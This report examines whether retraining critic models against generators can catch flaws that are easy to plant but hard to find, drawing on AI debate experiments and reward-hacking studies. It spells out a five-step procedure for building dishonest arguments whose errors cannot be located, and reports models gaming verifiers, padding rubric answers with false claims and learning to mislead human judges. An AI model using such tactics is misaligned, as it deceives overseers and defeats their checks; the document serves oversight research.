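# Can retraining critic models against generators close the gap between hiding flaws and finding them?

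## What does it mean to train a critic and a generator against each other?

Training a critic against a generator is a way to supervise machine-learning models when people cannot check all of the models' work. One model, the generator, produces work such as a program, a proof, an argument or a research report. A second model, the critic, judges that work or points out its flaws. The generator then trains on the critic's verdicts, and the critic trains on the generator's output. Some papers call the pair prover and verifier, or policy and reward model.

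Code review is the simplest example, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. A generator writes a large pull request (a set of proposed edits to a shared code base), and a critic looks for bugs in it. Suppose the new code calls a library function, and the version of the library in production behaves differently from its documentation. Every line looks right, but the program fails. If the critic's comment names the library version, a human has only that one thing to check. Without the comment, the human has to understand the whole pull request or trust it.

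Software companies already work this way. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reviews every pull request before a person looks at it, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a company post from October 2026. Changes in the lowest risk class need no human approval. In a GitHub test on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, AI reviewers caught most of the critical bugs but still missed many. Two leading models working together caught 66.2% of them at a budget of $3 per review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

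### One round of training

Adversarial retraining tries to improve both models at once. A round goes like this:

1. The generator writes many pull requests for a set of tasks.
2. Some source other than the critic labels each one sound or flawed.
3. Training adjusts the critic until its scores agree better with the labels, including on flawed work that it had passed.
4. The generator writes new pull requests and the updated critic scores them. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, shifts the generator towards work that scores well.
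5. The new generator's output goes into the next round's training data for the critic.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this loop at OpenAI on grade-school math problems with known answers. They trained the critic on half the problems and the generator on the other half. The critic learned from solutions by the initial generator and the generators of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. At the start of each round, they reset both models to their initial weights and carried over only the data.

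The two objectives are short. Let x be the task, z the work, y(x, z) the label (1 for sound, 0 for flawed) and c(x, z) the critic's score between 0 and 1. In round t:

Critic: choose cₜ to minimise E[ ℓ( cₜ(x, z), y(x, z) ) ], with z drawn from the generators of earlier rounds.

Generator: choose gₜ to maximise E[ cₜ(x, z) ] − β · D(gₜ, g₀), with z drawn from gₜ.

E is the average over tasks and work. The penalty ℓ is zero when the score and label agree, and it grows with the difference between them. D measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point g₀, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

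Only the critic's objective includes the label y, so the generator earns the same reward for a sound pull request as for a flawed one that the critic misses. Kirchner and colleagues call this basic version "Iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. They also tried generator rewards that depend on y. A "helpful" generator is rewarded for solutions that are convincing and correct, and a "sneaky" one for solutions that are convincing and wrong.

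A critic can also point to a specific flaw instead of only giving a score. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training on code and on short biographies, the critic has to name one thing that is likely to be wrong, such as an input on which the program fails. An outside checker then tests it. If the work fails there, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards swap. If R is the checker's result (1 if the work passes), the objective is max over g, min over c, of E[ R(x, z, c) ]. The generator is trained to raise the pass rate and the critic to lower it.

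Badly chosen rewards can make this kind of training fail before subtle flaws even become an issue. *V_1* (2026), which trains generation and verification together on code, describes an "empty solution loop". If the critic trains on pairs in which both answers are wrong, the generator may drift into producing blank answers, because they are easy to reject and the critic gets full reward for rejecting them. *V_1* therefore trains the critic only on pairs with at least one correct answer.

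### Why a frozen critic fails

Retraining the critic takes more work than training it once, but a frozen critic has to judge the generator's new output after learning only from the old. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as distribution shift, the ordinary statistical problem of fitting a model on one population and applying it to another. Here the generator's own training causes the shift and moves its output towards whatever the critic overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model under training apologised more and more until the run collapsed.

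*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows the mechanism with a judge simple enough to interpret, a small classifier that used eight features of an answer, including length, to tell expert answers from the model's own. When the model trained against a frozen copy of the judge, its answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), although the expert answers averaged 532. By then the judge usually scored the model's answers above the experts'. Refitting the judge during training kept the length near 648 tokens, and the trained model won 85.8% of comparisons against its original version, up from 58.1% with the frozen judge. When length was removed from the features, the two approaches produced nearly equal win rates (83.7% and 84.6%). The damage therefore came through length, a crude feature that is easier to refit against than a subtle bug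 in a pull request.

The code experiments in *RLAC* are closer to the case at issue. Over three rounds, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for a frozen critic but stayed above 39% for a retrained one. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to pass them without fixing its bugs.

### Where the labels come from

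Most of the difficulty is hidden in step 2 of the loop. Retraining can correct only labelled mistakes. If the labeller, whether a person or a program, misses a flaw, the flawed work enters the critic's training set as an example of sound work.

Sometimes there is ground truth, a source of correct labels that does not depend on the critic. The mathematics problems have known answers. Programs have test suites, but these can be flawed, and *RLAC* notes that its coding dataset contains noisy and incomplete ones. The biography task in the same paper shows how much training depends on correct labels. When *RLAC* replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, factual precision fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. With the checker's actual verdicts, it reached 0.817.

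Where no answer key exists, people can plant flaws for a critic to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for one that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Because the planted bug is known, it is easy to tell whether a critique finds it. But planted bugs differ from the ones models make by themselves. In this study, they were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the natural bugs that human raters had already caught. A critic might also learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of the flaw. The team trained separate models to detect tampering and found that small ones did poorly, though performance improved steadily with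 size.

The remaining source, human judgement, is the least reliable on hard material. McAleese and colleagues had contractors with a median of five years' Python experience review code for around fifty minutes per example, and the model critics still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The critics also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that human raters had marked "flawless". A critic retrained on those ratings would have learned to approve all of these examples. Usage data is also incomplete. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that programmers change their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's automated reviewer. This is decent evidence that the comments are useful, but it provides no information about bugs the reviewer never commented on.

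### The terms, with numbers

Take a critic that reads 100 flawed pull requests and 100 sound ones, and flags 70 of the flawed and 10 of the sound.

Its **false alarm rate**, the share of sound work that it flags, is 10%. Because flawed work is usually the minority, even this rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Among 1,000 pull requests of which 50 are flawed, the same critic would raise 35 correct flags and 95 false ones, and people stop reading a reviewer that is wrong that often. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept that their deployed reviewer misses some bugs so that it raises fewer false alarms. Over-sensitivity is less of a problem in a critic used only in training.

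A critic that flags 70% of flawed work and 10% of sound work has an **advantage** of 60 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. A critic that flags everything catches every bug, but its advantage is zero, the same as that of a critic that flips a coin.

**Completeness** means that correct work can get accepted. This critic accepts 90 of the 100 correct pull requests, so its completeness is 90% in the loose sense that experiments use. **Soundness** means that incorrect work cannot get accepted, even from the worst generator the critic could face. The critic accepts 30 of the 100 flawed pull requests in this batch, but if another generator trained against it gets 95 of 100 flawed ones accepted, its soundness should be judged by the 95. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness strictly as no accepted errors from any generator in the same model family. In practice, they settle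 for a low rate of accepted errors under a limited amount of attack.

An **equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own. Suppose the generator gains 10 points for passing review and loses 4 for working carefully. Careless work loses it no points but always contains a flaw. The critic loses 2 points for each close reading, which always catches the flaw, and 10 whenever it skims and lets a flaw through. In equilibrium, the generator is careless 20% of the time and the critic reads closely 40% of the time. At those rates, each side's two options give it the same average score, so neither can gain by switching.

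In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays its best reply. The outcome can depend heavily on who commits first. If the critic commits to reading 41% of submissions closely, the generator averages 5.9 for careless work and 6 for careful work, so its best reply is to be careful every time. If the generator instead commits first to being careless 19% of the time, the critic loses an average of 1.9 by skimming and 2 by reading closely, so it skims and misses all the resulting flaws.

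Published models of the game differ on which player commits first. Kirchner and colleagues have the critic commit first, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with the generator because their proof constructs the critic's strategy from a fixed generator. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, also have the generator commit first, and argue that ordinary retraining can fail to reach the equilibrium. In their account, each generator update doesn't account for how current outputs will affect the later critic, so the generator keeps exploiting the critic's blind spots and retraining reinforces them. They propose a correction to the update rule. The claim below is based instead on the amount of computation required.

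### The claim and the hope

This report examines the claim that adversarial retraining may not close the gap between hiding flaws and finding them, because hiding a flaw can take far less computation than finding it. Training could then settle on a generator whose flaws take too much computation for any critic of feasible size to find, and further rounds would not change that.

The opposing hope is that each round strengthens the critic, so that fewer flaws get past it. Every flaw it missed becomes a training example once labelled, and the generator has to try something new. Drawing on its work on coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026) writes in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves, and concludes that verification "must co-evolve with the generator". Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to expect the critic to keep pace: writing a correct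 change often takes a broad search, while refuting a bad one usually takes a few targeted checks. In the one-line game from *RLAC*, the ideal critic names a failing test whenever one exists, and the generator can then score only by writing code that passes every test.

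## Why can a flaw be easier to plant than to find?

A reviewer who already suspects the right line can quickly refute a bad pull request. Most of the effort goes into working out which line to suspect, and a generator can increase that effort with very little of its own. The pull request can simply be long, the search for the flaw can have no known shortcut, or the flaw can depend on a problem that cryptographers count on being hard. A bigger critic helps a lot with length but hardly at all with cryptography, so it matters which of these makes the flaw hard to find.

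### Length

Planting a flaw in a proof takes one altered step, however long the proof is, but finding it can take many checks. Suppose a proof has n = 10,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. A critic that checks k different steps at random finds the wrong one with probability k/n, so it has a 1% chance with 100 checks and needs 5,000 for an even chance.

This gap alone is not very worrying, because the generator had to write all 10,000 steps and a critic with a similar budget can read them all. Length becomes a serious problem when checking a step takes far more work than writing it, or when nobody writes the work out in full. In a recursive debate, for example, one debater splits a claim into two subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the claim is small enough for a human to judge. After 20 splits the full argument has 1,048,576 endpoints, and the debate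 reaches only one of them. An opponent who can tell at each split which half is wrong reaches the flaw in 20 choices, while one who has to guess reaches it about once in a million debates.

The k/n formula also assumes that a single wrong step ruins the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion fails only if at least 100 of the 10,000 steps are wrong. If exactly 100 are wrong, 100 random checks hit at least one of them about 64% of the time.

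*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose the generator reports that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, the generator must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks at random from the reported two thirds has at least a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a misreported paper, and with eleven picks it catches one about 96% of the time. Now suppose the generator reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One misreported paper is enough to flip the majority, and the critic has to check all 50 to rule that out.

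They also prove a limit on how efficiently flaws can be found. Suppose an argument has d levels, and at each level a random pick with well-chosen odds has a 1 in ρ chance of leading towards a flaw. Finding a flawed subclaim then takes on the order of ρᵈ queries to human judgement. With three levels, that is 64 queries for ρ = 4 and 125,000 for ρ = 50. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that returns only a yes or a no, so it does not cover a critic that can exploit the content of the subclaims.

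### Search without a short cut

A flaw can also be hard to find in work that is short enough to read in full. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, gives a stripped-down example. Two people disagree about whether any string of bits satisfies some condition. One says that none does and splits the claim into two cases: no such string starts with 0, and no such string starts with 1. The other has good reason to think that a string exists but cannot name one. Naming it would settle the matter, but if the string has 64 bits, a computer that tests a billion candidates per second needs up to 585 years to find it. A tester faces the same task with a ten-line function that fails on a single 64-bit input.

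A critic has to try every candidate only in the worst case. If the function compares its input with a fixed number, the critic can read that number from the code. Nobody knows a fast method that works on every search problem of this form, but many instances that come up in practice have enough structure for a good algorithm to solve them quickly, so a generator that needs a hard instance has to find one first.

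Cryptographers remove that element of luck by looking for problems where anyone can produce a hard instance in a fraction of a second, but nobody without the secret can solve a random one. Multiplying two large primes is the standard example. Pseudorandom generators, which are small programs whose output looks random to any feasible test, rely on the same sort of hardness.

### The factoring argument

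In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* used factoring to show how a false argument can be hard to refute. The question in their example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes, has any prime factors other than itself.

A fast test can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. One example uses a theorem of Fermat's, which says that if N is an odd prime, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 7 and 13, and the remainder gives no obvious hint of them. For RSA-2048, the same calculation takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop does in well under a second.

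The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it, so there are no factors at all. This costs almost nothing to write. Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, uses a version that cuts the whole range into many intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. The opponent knows from the fast test that at least one of these claims is false. But pointing to it is another matter, because anyone who could do so reliably could factor the number:

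1. The smaller prime is at most √N, so cut the range from 2 to √N in half and ask the critic which half the dishonest argument is wrong about.
2. Cut that half in two and ask again.
3. √N is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so after about 1,024 answers only one number is left, and it is the prime.

A critic of feasible size that answered these questions correctly would therefore be a feasible method of factoring numbers this large. Nobody has found such a method, though nobody has proved that there isn't one. This is an example of an obfuscated argument, because both sides can know that it is wrong without being able to say where. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Brown-Cohen also co-wrote, formalizes the gap by describing a dishonest side that needs only polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, to write an argument that takes the honest side exponential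 time to refute.

The fast test needs a proof that it works, and the dishonest debater can in turn allege a mistake somewhere in that proof without saying where. A judge who knows no number theory then hears each debater accuse the other of an error that neither can point to. Sampling a step from each proof is unlikely to settle the dispute, because every step of the honest proof is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

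Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would trouble a real debate. The honest debater could explain that searching a primality proof for mistakes is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is decent evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor isn't evidence of anything. Judges could learn to reject this type of dishonest argument immediately. Barnes and Christiano were worried because people arguing about ordinary physics seemed able to do the same thing less conspicuously.

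### The human debate experiments

The worry came from experiments on AI debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human picks the winner, and the verdict serves as the reward. The OpenAI team had people play the models, with debaters who understood the physics arguing before judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other used any means that worked to defend a wrong one. The second debater was in the position of a generator trying to get past a critic.

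Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought and little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and returned to the most persuasive part of their case. The team then made debaters break their arguments into short claims and dispute one claim at a time, but dishonest debaters switched to using ambiguous terms. In the ice puzzle, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the trapped air, and the debater chose whichever meaning suited the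 claim under attack. The team found rule changes that it believed dealt with both tricks.

Barnes and colleagues found no rule that dealt with the next problem. In an early case, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she invoked Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and concluded that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

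*Debate update* turns the trick into a procedure:

1. Start with the answer to defend, true or not.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
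5. Do the same for each of those two claims, and keep going.

If the answer is wrong, then either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer. The debater chose the subclaim so that nobody, the debater included, could say which. A version in formal logic shows how evenly the error spreads. To defend a false statement F, take any statement A with a 50% chance of being true, and claim both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Then take two more such statements, B and C, and replace each of the two claims with a pair:

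- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

| A | The other statement that matters | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | (2.1) |
| true | C is false | (2.2) |
| false | B is true | (1.1) |
| false | B is false | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being false. This is a deliberately built case of the k/n problem with n = 1,024, and the builder knows no more than anyone else about where the flaw is.

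English sentences don't split as cleanly as logical formulas. Still, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three of the questions, which involved an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these trees, they saw no way to tell which half held the mistake, and no easier way to find it than looking at every node.

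They had hoped that honest arguments would look different. But when they wrote out honest argument trees for comparison, one had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the endpoints, the two sides disagreed over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. To rule for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim in a subject the judge had never studied, and the researchers thought this was probably too much to ask.

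They concluded that debate can verify an argument only when random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it still holds with a few errors. Debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and the authors believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. If the budget does cover checking that many steps, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge read it all.

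Later work relies heavily on these experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for its claim that debate training gives the right answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the experiments and is a likely attractor in some settings. Barnes was more careful, telling Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at producing them. She said she might find an odd argument in mechanics fishy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like. When a commenter on *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, the answer was "not systematically". The Bernoulli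 case shows the problem turning up unplanned, but there is no success rate for either side, and people who were looking for the effect constructed the published trees.

### Does the generator know where the flaw is?

The contractors who planted bugs for McAleese and colleagues knew where those bugs were. A generator can also have this information about its own flaws, and a critic can then question the generator instead of searching the work.

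The OpenAI team addressed this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, which is easy with a model but had to be approximated with people. The opponent can later question the saved copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate and so cannot adjust its answers to fit. In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. When pressed, it narrows this to a claim that there are 5 primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are two only if 5 itself is included, and then the argument counts 5 twice. The saved copy has to choose a meaning, and it says "between" means more than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the claim of two primes is false. Had the copy chosen the other meaning, the opponent would have attacked the way the intervals fit together. If the copy gives different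 answers when the opponent repeats the question, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

The team assumed that the two debaters are copies of one model. Cross-examination works best in that case because the honest copy has all the information the dishonest copy has. That information would be harder to get with a separately trained critic.

In the interval argument, the generator contains no record of where the flaw is. If the critic asks which interval contains the factor, the truthful answer is that each one is very probably empty. Every saved copy of the generator gives that same answer, so the critic can't expose a contradiction. Rewarding confession or reading the generator's internal state wouldn't help either, because the location isn't there to be found. Obfuscated arguments therefore survived the rule changes that dealt with evasion and ambiguity, which work only if the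 debater knows what to hide.

It isn't necessarily unusual for a generator to be unable to locate its own flaw. Most programmers don't know where their bugs are, but someone who runs the right test still finds them. The problem arises when no feasible search can find the flaw either.

Knowing where a flaw is can also depend on having made the problem. Someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors, but someone who receives only the product does not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for the critic to exploit this. The critic multiplies two primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the generator. If the copy asserts, as confidently as before, that no interval contains a factor, the critic reveals a factor. This doesn't locate the flaw in the original argument, but it shows the judge that the generator makes such assertions without grounds.

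For this to work, the critic must be able to make up problems whose answers it already knows, and the generator must be unable to tell them from real ones. Some problems don't meet the first condition. For example, a hash function scrambles its input into a short output that nobody can feasibly work back from. Nobody can feasibly make up a puzzle with a known answer when the task is to find an input that produces one prescribed output. A puzzle-setter who may choose the output can do it easily by picking an input, scrambling it and publishing the result.

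A commenter raised a simpler objection, that the fresh copy could just answer "I don't know". The judge needs a reason to think the new problem is as hard as the old one before holding that answer against the generator, and the person who replied in the thread conceded that nobody knew how to state such a similarity usefully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since moved to prover-estimator debate, where the critic assigns probabilities instead of pointing at a step.

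### How common are such arguments outside cryptography?

A commenter on Brown-Cohen's post suspected that obfuscated arguments are possible only in particular circumstances, which people might learn to recognise. Such an argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many endpoints. This is easy with prime factors, because a factor could be almost anywhere, but the commenter thought it might be "often knowably hard" for other subjects. To test this, the commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself and seeing what gets in the way.

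The same commenter gave an example that points the other way. Models learn many things from large numbers of examples, and claims learned this way are hard to defend step by step. Barnes had described the difficulty to Filan. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, a debater could defend the rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the data and inviting the opponent to challenge either claim. But no efficient model records how each rule did on each example, so neither side could tell which half of a false claim was wrong. This argument has the same structure as the factoring argument, but it involves an everyday kind of knowledge. The commenter wasn't fully persuaded even here, because a sustained lie, for instance about how to translate a language that the model had learned without parallel texts, might contradict itself fairly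 quickly.

The reply distinguished weak obfuscated arguments, which it held occur often, from strong ones. A generator asked for the best design or plan returns the best one it found in the time available. A better one probably exists, but nobody can name it. In most such cases, a critic with more resources can find the better answer, so one can give each side extra resources in turn and see whether the verdict flips. Factoring is different because partial effort doesn't help: a critic that searches a thousand times longer is still extremely likely to find nothing. On this view, the open question is whether gaps that wide ever occur without some extra structure that a critic could use.

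A counting example from Barnes and colleagues shows that a debater can hide a flaw without cryptography. The debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a small range have some property, but for large ranges they can only estimate. In one large range, both know the true total. The dishonest debater overstates it by, say, 8, and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves in line with the estimates. The opponent can't tell which half is wrong and picks one at random. The expected excess in that half is 4, then 2 after the next split, then 1. After ten splits it is 8/1,024, and by then the claim about the remaining range is most likely true. The trick only requires that estimating takes less computation than counting. A critic that can do all 1,024 small counts wins every time, so the difficulty comes from the length of the full check.

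The physics trees look more like the counting example than like factoring. They worked against a judge who had ten minutes and an opponent who could follow only one path. The honest trees, which were meant to be comparable, ran to dozens of nodes, which a patient expert could go through in a day or two. Barnes and Christiano's procedure would let a debater keep splitting, but no one has shown that a natural-language argument stays coherent through the thousands of splits that would put it beyond a large critic. The honest debaters may also have chosen fragile arguments when sturdier ones, resting on several independent lines of evidence, were available. The weak form of the problem therefore seems common, and a bigger critic is a reasonable answer to it. The strong form has a clear example in factoring and a plausible one in knowledge absorbed from training data, but no one has yet demonstrated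 it in the kind of work people would ask a generator to do.

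## How could training lead a generator to flaws its critic misses, without any intent to deceive?

Most bugs that reach production are ones that reviewers missed, even when no programmer tried to hide them, because the reviewers caught the others. A critic filters a generator's work in the same way, and training then makes the generator more likely to produce work like what passed. If an accepted pull request contains a bug, the update reinforces whatever habit led to the bug along with everything else. The update uses only the score, so this happens whether or not the generator represents the bug as a bug. Even a generator that couldn't locate its own flaws, like the debater in the factoring example, can end up with only the flaws its critic misses.

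### An illustration with 1,000 drafts

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are sound, 80 have a flaw that is easy to find and 20 have one that is hard to find. The critic accepts 95% of the sound drafts and catches 95% of the easy flaws but only 5% of the hard ones. After a round of retraining, it catches 99% of the easy flaws but still only 5% of the hard ones.

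| | Drafts written | First critic accepts | Retrained critic accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Easy flaw | 80 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Hard flaw | 20 | 19 | 19 |

The first critic lets 23 flawed drafts through, and 19 of them (83%) have hard flaws. The retrained critic does a little better, letting through about 20. The share with hard flaws rises to 96% because the retrained critic catches more of the drafts with other flaws. Drafts with hard flaws make up about 2% of accepted work with either critic, roughly their share of the original drafts, because they pass exactly as often as sound ones.

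Repeating the selection doesn't change this. Suppose each new generator writes the three kinds of draft in the same proportions as the drafts the first critic accepted in the previous round. Easy flaws disappear within a few rounds, and hard flaws settle at 20 for every 900 sound drafts. The flawed share of the generator's work therefore falls from 10% to 2.2%, and it stays there however long training continues.

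Meanwhile, the critic's advantage falls sharply. On the original drafts, the first critic flags 77 of the 100 flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones, an advantage of 72 points. The same critic's advantage is 16 points on the next generator's drafts and 1 point a round later. It falls because the flaws this critic could catch are gone, not because the critic has become worse. The generator's work can therefore be much better late in training than at the start, even when the critic's advantage is low.

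### When hard flaws multiply

The share of drafts with hard flaws changes once their pass rate differs from that of sound drafts. If drafts with hard flaws pass 98% of the time and sound ones 95%, the same copying rule brings hard flaws to about 10% of the generator's drafts after 50 rounds and to half after about 120. If drafts with hard flaws pass only 90% of the time, their share falls below 0.2% after 50 rounds. This helps retraining, because a critic only has to reject drafts with hard flaws slightly more often than sound ones to eventually drive them out.

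Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same task and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. If p is the share of wrong answers, then on average

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the critic's advantage. When J is positive, wrong answers die out; when it is zero, their share stays put; when it is negative, they take over. The equation resembles the one biologists use for natural selection. To test it, the team trained a small model on Python tasks while corrupting the rewards by set amounts, and accuracy went from rising to falling as J crossed zero. The p² term also means that rare flaws disappear slowly, even when the critic has an edge on them.

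This basic model assumes that every wrong answer to a task has the same chance of passing. In the illustration, J is 0.9 for easy flaws and 0 for hard ones, so training removes only the easy ones. J across all the first drafts is 0.72, from which the basic model would wrongly predict that all flaws vanish. A critic can therefore have high average accuracy and still do no better than chance on the flaws that remain after training.

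Flawed work can score higher than sound work when the critic rewards bold claims. An invented statistic looks more complete than an admission that the data are unclear. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A critic model scored each answer against a checklist written for that question. Every 25 training steps, the team took the checklist items for which the model had newly earned credit and asked three stronger models whether it deserved the credit. With a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini), the share of these items for which all three rejected the credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger critic, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

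The stronger critic didn't solve the problem, because the checklists themselves favoured bold answers. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded getting facts right or leaving things out. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 and factual correctness had fallen by 0.85. The evidence is correlational, but the incentive is clear, since a false claim earns credit if it matches a checklist item and is barely penalized otherwise.

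The same experiments offer little evidence that flaws become harder to catch during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by type, such as those the answer only partly met and those where it was merely on the right topic. The mix barely changed during training. However, these critics were frozen, so nothing was removing the easier types.

Training can also favor flawed work because it is easier to produce. A careful attempt at a hard task often fails, and the critic rejects it. A shortcut can then pass more often than a careful attempt, even if it passes less often than sound work. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. The critics were language models that compared its answers with reference answers, and some accepted nonsense. One accepted a single opening brace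 as correct on 63% of problems.

The original model solved about one in six hard problems, and the gullible critics at first accepted around 20% of its answers to them. A brace passed 63% of the time, a big improvement. On easy problems, the critics already accepted 61% to 67% of the model's answers, so a brace offered no clear gain. GRPO widens this gap because it gives a success a larger boost when most of the group fails. Here the boost was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones, although Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce such answers occasionally. For a generator of pull requests, the danger is greatest on tasks it can rarely do properly.

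### The experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people miss the errors that remain after training. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model with a reward that imitates people's ratings. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a model of how people rate such arguments or from a model of general preferences, built from users' comparisons of chatbots on a website. In the other task, a coding model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for a problem. The researchers chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

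The team then hired 35 readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Change in approval rate | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
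|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. Before training, its wrong arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, they were consistent, and readers found their made-up evidence more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some of these programs passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The programming reward did not involve reviewers, but by learning to pass two simple tests, the model apparently learned to pass reviewers' simple tests too.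 When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

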